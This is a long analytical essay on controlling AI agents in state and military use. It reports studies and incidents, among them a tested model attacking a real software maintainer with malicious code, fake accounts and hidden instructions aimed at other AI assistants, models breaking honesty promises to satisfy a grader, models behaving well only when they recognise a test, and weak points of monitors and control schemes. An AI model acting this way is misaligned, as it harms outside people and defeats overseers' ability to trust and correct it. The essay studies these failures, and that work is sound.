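In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

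In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were not. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model continues from a summary of what it has done. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.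 They let the model continue from there, with simulated tools in place of the internet. They also asked it directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and outside the test, but it attacked in every run even with sixteen. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

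The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than the facts from which models should have inferred it. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. If Mythos 5 had mostly made honest mistakes about its task, as Donnithorne thinks officers often do with ambiguous policies, some of those mistakes should have erred on the side of caution. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, though they had little information about the training.

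Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

They then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, where attacking an outsider might help but was not part of the task.

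| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
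| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but the reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning included a correct statement that the results it was getting were fabricated.

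The newer Anthropic models' good conduct is encouraging but ambiguous. They considered much more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have better values, or they may have been better at recognising a test, just as an officer who behaves well in front of an inspector may or may not behave that way otherwise.

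These experiments don't test the latest codes, since they predate OpenAI's revision and Microsoft has not yet trained a model on its draft. They do show that a model's opinions about right conduct can be weak evidence of how it will behave. Mythos 5 gave the right answers but behaved worse than they implied. Surveys of officers have a similar weakness, but the error seems to be in the opposite direction, because retired officers approve of more disobedience than serving ones openly commit.

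### Pleasing the promotion board

Reinforcement learning is something like a promotion board for models. A grader, often automatic, scores a model's attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to do what the grader rewards. As long as the two agree, nobody can tell from its behaviour which it has learned.

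Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed only at improving its abilities, with no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. They taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and taught the other the reverse. They chose this method partly because a model that read such claims in its instructions might recognise a test.

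Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version followed the grader far more closely than the early one. In the left-hand case, it also acted against what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted. Coding tests gave a similar result with documents that described harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leaders, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

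Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training models to please a particular authority, and it identified the right one. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on its tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original model.

The tests used unfinished versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. They also covered mostly coding, and a model that thinks about its grader while writing software may not do so in conversation. Within those limits, this is unusually good evidence about motive. Historians of civil-military relations can't observe how the same general would have acted if he had believed that his promotion board wanted something else.

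Rewards do work on a model like this. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time. It behaves like the officer in Feaver's theory, and the worry is what it would do when it expects no judge or a careless one.

Selection also affects a model more deeply than it affects an officer. A promotion board chooses among people whose characters were largely formed by their families and schools, and an officer can flatter the board without respecting it. Training changes the model itself. If the grader can't tell when work only looks good, training can make the model produce such work habitually, and every copy of the model will have the same habit.

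### What developers can do that armies cannot

AISI could start Mythos 5 repeatedly from the same point and change one part of what it knew to see how its behaviour changed. Historians have no such test for the meeting at Newburgh in 1783, because nobody can rerun it without George Washington to see whether the officers would still have backed Congress. Even so, a small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model attacks in 3 of 25 runs, its true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent.

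The reruns also took place in a simulation, which the model might have recognised. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. That seems right, because Mythos 5 also claimed that real people were simulated. Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

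Developers also keep far more complete records than any army. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity after four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. The two recurring faults Anthropic identified in these incidents were a tendency to disregard evidence that the model was on the real internet and a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task.

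AISI could also read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. That reasoning may be incomplete, so researchers have begun to examine the models' internal activity as well. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that did this for Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5 per cent of the episodes sampled, it found signs that the model was taking account of a grader, although neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, its behaviour changed and its training scores fell, which suggests that it had been using that representation to score well. No minister can examine a general's loyalty this directly, but monitoring models is generally becoming harder as they grow more capable.

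Finally, developers can retrain a model that behaves badly, while a government can only dismiss a bad general and hope that his successor is better. Retraining works well if the model had misunderstood what its developers wanted, but less well if it mainly tries to satisfy the grader. If such a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it gets full marks, and the training has nothing to correct. If it gets caught, it may learn only that the grader rewards good behaviour in this kind of situation. An earlier study that Højmark and colleagues cite gives this worry some preliminary support. It found that training against bad behaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

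## Whether divided command, locks and limited mandates would work on AI agents

If training can't reliably give an AI agent good motives, its principal can still limit what it is able to do. A coded lock stops a missile officer from launching without the code, whether he is loyal, treacherous or mad. Because controls like this don't depend on motives, they should carry over to AI agents better than pay or punishment. Divided command, locks and limited mandates each have a fairly close counterpart for AI agents, but each also relied on something about soldiers or weapons that may not be true of software.

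| Military control | Counterpart for an AI agent | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations that expire | A budget of money and computing power that runs out unless a person renews it | Some serious harm costs almost nothing |
| Coded locks | Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, that someone else holds | An agent may need permission hundreds of times a day |
| Rotation of officers | Short assignments, with no memory kept between them | The replacement may be a copy of the same model |
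| Counterbalancing | Agents from different developers that check one another | Different models often make the same mistakes, and none has a unit to lose |

### Budgets, credentials and short assignments

An expiring budget stops an agent faster than it stops an army. Soldiers can live on credit or plunder for months after a legislature stops paying them, but a model stops running as soon as its computers are shut off. Still, a budget limits only the harm that takes much money or computing power, and an agent with permission to delete a company's records can do so for a few pence. The limit also has to cover all copies of an agent together. If a company allows each copy £500 a day and runs 1,000 copies, they can spend £500,000 a day.

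*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought on how a few people could use AI to seize power, suggests a similar control on computing power. When AI systems do AI research, projects that use a lot of computing power could require more people to sign off. These projects are the most likely to produce models with secret loyalties that nobody else can detect.

An agent's credentials can be more precise than a lock on a bomb, because a credential can expire after a minute or cover a single payment. But a nuclear lock guards an action that governments hope never to take, while an agent that runs a warehouse acts all day. If it asks for permission 600 times a day and each request takes a minute to review, its supervisor has ten hours of work and will probably start approving requests without reading them.

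Forethought also wants humans to have a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, hard-coded so that it works whatever the AI has learned. An off-switch has its own always/never problem, because an enemy who got control of it could disarm the whole force. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Donald Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, which rules out letting a company hold the switch. A switch that only the government can use protects it from its own weapons, but doesn't protect the country if the government misuses them.

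An agent that keeps no memory between assignments has even less opportunity to find fellow plotters than an officer who moves every year, because it can't remember whom it has dealt with. But if its replacement is a copy of the same model, the replacement is likely to share its dispositions. Copies may not need time to build trust either, since each can predict fairly well what another would do. Rotating between different models would be closer to the military practice. Either way, the new agent lacks useful knowledge of the job, and letting the old one leave notes for it restores some of the continuity that rotation is meant to break.

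### How independent different models are

Members of a presidential guard have a reason to resist a coup because they could lose their unit if it succeeds. An AI agent has no unit to lose, so having a second agent check the first is useful mainly if the two go wrong on different occasions.

Human counterweights also work because soldiers have separate loyalties and can't easily coordinate. Copies of one model can act together without communicating because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation.

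Suppose a company requires three AI approvers to agree before an agent can make a large payment, and each wrongly approves 1 bad payment in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve about 1 bad payment in a million. If the approvers are identical, they may all approve about 1 in 100. Even if only a tenth of each approver's mistakes come from a cause that affects all three, they will all approve about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

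Using models from different developers ought to reduce the overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers, so progress in AI may be increasing the overlap.

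Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, they are worth

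*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel.

Choosing models from different developers barely helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same one, and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. People disagreed about many of these sentences, but the panel was still equivalent to only two independent judges on a separate test with definite right answers. Kohli estimates that ten human judges were equivalent to between four and six independent ones, so people also share errors, though less than the models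 do.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a slightly better result, with ten AI judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Using different models therefore reduced the overlap in errors in that study, but much of it remained.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used a task closer to controlling a weapon than judging sentences is. It repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 students independently wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students' programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies, and 48 of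 the resulting programs passed an initial test. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with an expected 115 if their failures had been independent. The most common fault, found in many programs, was to use the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times in a million, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. But that protection is valuable, as the worst possible trio failed 419 times while the worst program failed 10,469 times. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, similarly found across 224 programming problems and twelve models that the models' failures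 were not independent, but that mixing models partly helped.

All these studies measure mistakes rather than misconduct, and models may differ more in how they behave than in what they get wrong. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, for example, even models from one developer differed widely in how often they attacked outsiders. These results cover how each model behaves alone, so they don't show whether one would stop another. But they suggest that a second model could be better at stopping another model's misconduct than at catching a plausible request that would fool them both.

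### Teams that check less than one agent

Dividing a task among agents can also cause failures that none of them would have caused alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in their scenario if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose. A single agent did all the work in some runs, while in others a manager split it among eight programmers, all using the same model.

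With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program instead of a single agent. With two slightly older models, it was about 35 points lower. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it if they did notice. Across all the models, the gap between single agents and teams averaged 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

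Each programmer on the team had a limited mandate and mostly kept to it. Principals usually want this, because an agent that goes beyond its task can do harm. But nobody's task included asking whether the whole program was safe. Stanley McChrystal's view of himself as a "technician" had left a similar gap in Afghanistan.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that giving the agents a group chat and having them review one another's work did not reliably solve the problem, even when the reviewers were explicitly told to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any part of it, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, and raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team.

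The size of the problem varied widely. On the task of building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview's team did only 3 points worse than a single agent, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and business goals, which many real tasks don't.

Even so, the successful remedy is awkward for anyone who hopes to control AI agents by dividing their power, because it gives one agent back some of the authority that the division took away. The reviewers could demand changes, much as a Chinese political officer can withhold his agreement, but that was not enough. The safety lead could change anything, so the principal then has to control the safety lead, most sensibly by making it answer to a person.

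### Several suppliers and a limit on command

Forethought worries mainly that a president, general or company head will use AI agents to seize power, rather than that the agents will seize it for themselves. A coup now needs soldiers to cooperate, but autonomous weapons could remove that need. A company could also build weapons that its own leaders secretly control. Forethought proposes two outside controls, one on who makes military AI and the other on who commands it.

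The first is that armed forces should buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert enough of them for a coup. Forethought adds that this won't work if all the suppliers rely on AI from the same developer, because that developer could subvert all the weapons. The underlying models therefore have to come from several developers too. According to the studies of shared errors, even separately developed models may have the same weaknesses.

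The second proposal is that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could keep its ordinary chain of command and put junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general could use a large force only through human subordinates. Or it could let a large group of weapons act together but require several people to approve any orders given to the group. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

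The chain of command gives less protection against a coup when each officer controls more weapons. Suppose a coup would take 2,000 autonomous weapons. A plotter would need 100 junior officers if each commanded 20 weapons, but only two if each commanded 1,000. Armed forces will be tempted to give each officer more weapons, because needing fewer people is one of the main attractions of autonomous weapons.

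The US government has moved towards using several AI suppliers in 2026, though for different reasons. In a June memorandum, Trump criticised earlier dependence on single vendors and ordered agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several. In August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal AI portal that already had Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

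Suppliers have proved a weak check on the government itself, because it can switch companies. Forethought had hoped that contracts would restrain officials, since a government can't rewrite a company's terms of service on its own. In February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic from federal contracts because it would not loosen its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The June memorandum directed agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

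Replacing a supplier takes time, which gives the supplier some bargaining power. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its last classified work off Anthropic's models. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

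*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) treats this bargaining power as the danger. It argues that a company can limit what a state may do with its own forces by changing a model, restricting its use or threatening to withdraw it. In Wei and Shu's design, the state keeps the logs, chooses which version of a model to run and authorises every important action. The models are replaceable, and their output can't trigger an action by itself. Wei and Shu have not tested the design.

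Both sides have a point, because they are guarding against different failures. An elected government that needs a company's permission to use its army has lost some civilian control. But if the executive breaks the constitution, suppliers it can easily replace can do little to stop it, so courts, the legislature or the people who carry out orders have to restrain it.

The United States is also reorganising who commands autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). A combatant command is a single headquarters that directs forces from several services. Each service will set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*,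 2026). The components would not be counterweights in De Bruin's sense if they all answered to the same commander. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the plan (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Whether the command breaches Forethought's limit will depend more on how many people an order has to pass through before the weapons act than on the command's existence.

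### Who answers for an agent's actions

Adding people to the chain of command also keeps someone in it who can be held responsible. Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that armed forces should treat AI agents as subordinates. Nichols points out that a person who fails can be retrained, dismissed or punished, whereas an AI agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. A commander can delegate a task to an agent but not the responsibility for it, so he has to answer for every risk the agent creates, including those from orders that agents give to other agents.

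This is a sensible way to rescue Feaver's theory, because punishment can deter the officer who decides whether to use the agent and how closely to watch it, even if it does not deter the agent. The June memorandum applies a similar idea to civil liberties, making commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting them when their organisations use AI.

Holding a commander responsible improves his conduct only if he can affect the result. If agents issue thousands of instructions that no person wrote, he may lose his post over something he couldn't have foreseen. He might respond by refusing to use agents, or by approving everything.

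A commander is worse off if his agents are copies that fail together, as Nichols recognises. Suppose he has 1,000 agents, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, he sees about one failure a day and learns what to correct. If they all fail in the same circumstances, he may see no failures for nearly three years and then 1,000 in one day, so a long clean record would be weak evidence that the agents are reliable.

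Nichols suggests starting with trial units of ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology, with agents doing the rest of the work. The units would record every model version, order and human intervention, and would not use physical force. His practical evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from running dozens of agents in his basement as a hobby to buy computer parts, but the trials would produce better evidence.

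He also wants agents that can continue a mission when they lose contact with their commander. This conflicts with requiring credentials that someone else holds or budgets that need renewal. The British government faces the same choice with its missile submarines, and it trusts the crews. A commander who lets AI agents operate this way has to trust their training.

### How much useful work survives

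Tight limits can make an agent safe by making it nearly useless. Suppose an agent can finish a 20-step job in half an hour, and a person takes 15 minutes to answer each request for approval. If every step needs approval, the job takes five and a half hours. If only two steps need it, perhaps making a payment and deleting old records, the job takes one hour.

Requiring several approvers has a drawback too. Suppose each of the three approvers in the earlier example also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good payments.

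| Approvers | All three approve a bad payment | At least one refuses a good payment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14% |
| Identical | 1 in 100 | 5% |

Making three approvers independent makes them safer but also more likely to hold up legitimate actions, just as requiring a second officer makes a nuclear weapon harder to misuse but less certain to fire. The company may gladly accept the delay for a payment of a million pounds, but it won't for a box of printer paper.

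Governments put coded locks on nuclear weapons but not on rifles. The same reasoning supports strict limits on the few agent actions that would be disastrous or irreversible, and looser limits on the rest. An agent can do a lot of reading, calculating and drafting under Wei and Shu's rule that its output can't trigger an action, although a person who acts on a wrong analysis can still do harm.

Forethought warns that overcautious rules are harder to introduce and easier for an ambitious leader to remove, because he can truthfully complain that they slow everyone down. For some AI research that could be used for good or harm, it suggests having people review the logs afterwards and requiring advance approval only for the largest projects. Later review doesn't interrupt the work, but reviewers have to read the logs before any damage becomes permanent.

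## Whether AI agents serving the state should refuse unlawful orders

Budgets, credentials and off-switches let the person who controls them restrain an AI agent, so they don't help when that person orders the agent to do something unlawful. A president who orders soldiers to arrest the parliament has to worry that they will refuse or stall. If he gives the order to AI agents instead, he faces that risk only if someone has built them to refuse.

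### What a ruler stops needing

Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this spreads power through a society. AI agents that did these people's jobs could all be loyal to one person. In Singh's account of coups, a plotter's main difficulty is persuading officers that other officers will join. A plotter whose weapons all obeyed him would not need to persuade anyone. After the coup, strikes would do little to stop him, because he could replace the strikers, and in time his own allies, with AI.

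Forethought doesn't expect government AI to be loyal to leaders by default, since many people will scrutinise it. It worries more about AI that governments adopt in a hurry. In one of its scenarios, a country buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. This could happen even if the people who bought the robots weren't planning a coup.

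Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it. They argue that states serve their citizens largely because states need their labour, taxes and military service. A government that wanted a motivated army drawn from the general population had a reason to educate people and extend political rights to them. If machines did the fighting and policing, and taxes on AI profits paid for the machines, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

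Military service can't be the whole explanation, because Costa Rica has had no army since 1948 and has remained a democracy. But Costa Rica still needs its people's work and taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken states' need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once.

An agent that refused unlawful orders might stop the plotter Forethought describes. It would do much less to prevent the gradual change, because a legislature that no longer needs its citizens can change the law so that every order is lawful. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend.

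### Agents that are loyal within the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in high-stakes work, such as government, to serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Legal duties currently fall on persons, so it means little to say that an AI must obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore make AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, want to give AIs rights so that they have something to lose.

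Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and reason about them. Future agents could also look up new cases and consult a lawyer on hard questions.

One alternative is to punish the officials who misuse the agents. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan reply that immunity rules often protect officials and the state even when they break the law, and that a public servant should refuse an illegal order rather than obey it and accept the penalty. AI also makes abuses harder to prove. Tax officials who single out the president's opponents for audits have to talk to one another, and any of them might testify. AI agents could single out the same people without leaving a record that anyone had decided to target them.

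Another alternative is to train agents to follow ethical principles. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think some of this is desirable, but they prefer the law as the main limit because elected legislatures make it and courts interpret it. People who distrust an AI company's values may still accept a statute.

They suggest that Congress enforce the requirement through its control of government spending. The government would have to show, by a method Congress specified, that AI agents follow the law before it could deploy them for surveillance, prosecution, policing or prisons. Agents that design leaflets for national parks might be exempt. This is a better use of Congress's control over spending than threatening to stop paying an existing army, because an agent that hasn't been deployed can't resist losing its funding.

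It is hard to show that an agent would refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent obeys the law when nobody is watching, or that it has no hidden password that makes it disregard the law. Claude Mythos 5 carried out an attack that it called harmful when asked, so passing an exam in constitutional law would be weak evidence that an agent would act lawfully. Testers would have to give the agent realistic unlawful orders and see what it did, then repeat the tests whenever anyone retrained it.

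### Commanders who decide every lawful use

The opposing view is that a company or model that blocks a lawful order breaches civilian control, because it puts its own judgement above that of the elected government. Voters choose the people who decide when to use force, but not the people who train AI models. On this view, Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong binds software suppliers as much as generals.

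Cavalry officers refused to act against Ulster in 1914. If AI agents could refuse orders in the same way, a government could lose the use of a whole army at once because the makers of one model disliked a policy.

A person can hold this view without trusting the current president. People who like one supplier's limits today may hate another's in ten years. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a use of AI that it thinks dangerous, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Commanders also need to know before a battle what their equipment will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

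The argument is strongest when the law is clear and courts can enforce it. Otherwise, "lawful" in practice means whatever the executive's own lawyers will approve, and the executive is only one of the public's agents.

### Limits that developers keep

Some people therefore want developers to keep a few fixed limits of their own. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, argues that a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes rules out very little. Few American statutes restrict which weapons the military may use, and none of those is relevant to AI. No court has decided whether the Constitution requires a person to direct autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own regulations.

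A user also doesn't break such a promise by doing something that is only arguably illegal. The essay gives a hypothetical example of autonomous drones stationed in every country, with orders to attack that country's leader if they determine that this would serve American interests. The lawyer thinks this should be illegal but isn't clearly illegal now. Getting a ruling before an attack would also be hard, since a court might say that nobody yet had grounds to sue.

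OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause has no effect where none of these requires human control. OpenAI later added a ban on deliberately tracking "U.S. persons or nationals", including through the use of purchased data. According to the essay, that wording still leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners in the country temporarily.

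The lawyer would prefer procedural limits, under which a company would review new uses of its AI and could withdraw from bad ones, and people would keep a meaningful part in decisions about autonomous weapons. But a right to review each new use gives a company a continuing role in government decisions, which defenders of elected authority oppose. A short list of forbidden uses is cruder, but the government can read it before signing. The essay also says Congress should write new laws on government AI, which would leave developers less to decide.

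### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

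That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a judgement that could change as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address.

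The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. So the dispute was more about who could rule out an operation than about any planned one.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that his other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the supply chain or use emergency powers to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal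 agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two different laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic could see this as flexibility, but a commander could see it as more like a veto than a flat prohibition would be, because he would not know the answer until he called.

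On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, and had not given Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also struck down the wider measures, including an order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic. Her ruling protects a company that refuses the government's terms from some kinds of punishment, but she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the government does not have to accept the company's terms.

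The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it thought essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must determine "how best to balance the competing risks". Judge Karen Henderson, who had seemed sympathetic to the government in Mark Kelly's case, dissented.

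The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

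Both courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier that limits lawful uses of its product, so neither had to decide whether an AI agent should refuse an unlawful order. Even Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy doesn't include a right to give such an order.

### Who judges an order when it arrives

An agent that refuses only unlawful orders needs a way to tell which ones are unlawful. If it accepts the word of the president's lawyers, it will obey any president who appoints agreeable lawyers. If it relies on its own reading of the Constitution, the company that trained it gains a great deal of influence over constitutional law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open how agents should handle uncertainty. They also ask whether Congress can require agents to refuse unlawful orders without intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and think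 there are good arguments that it can.

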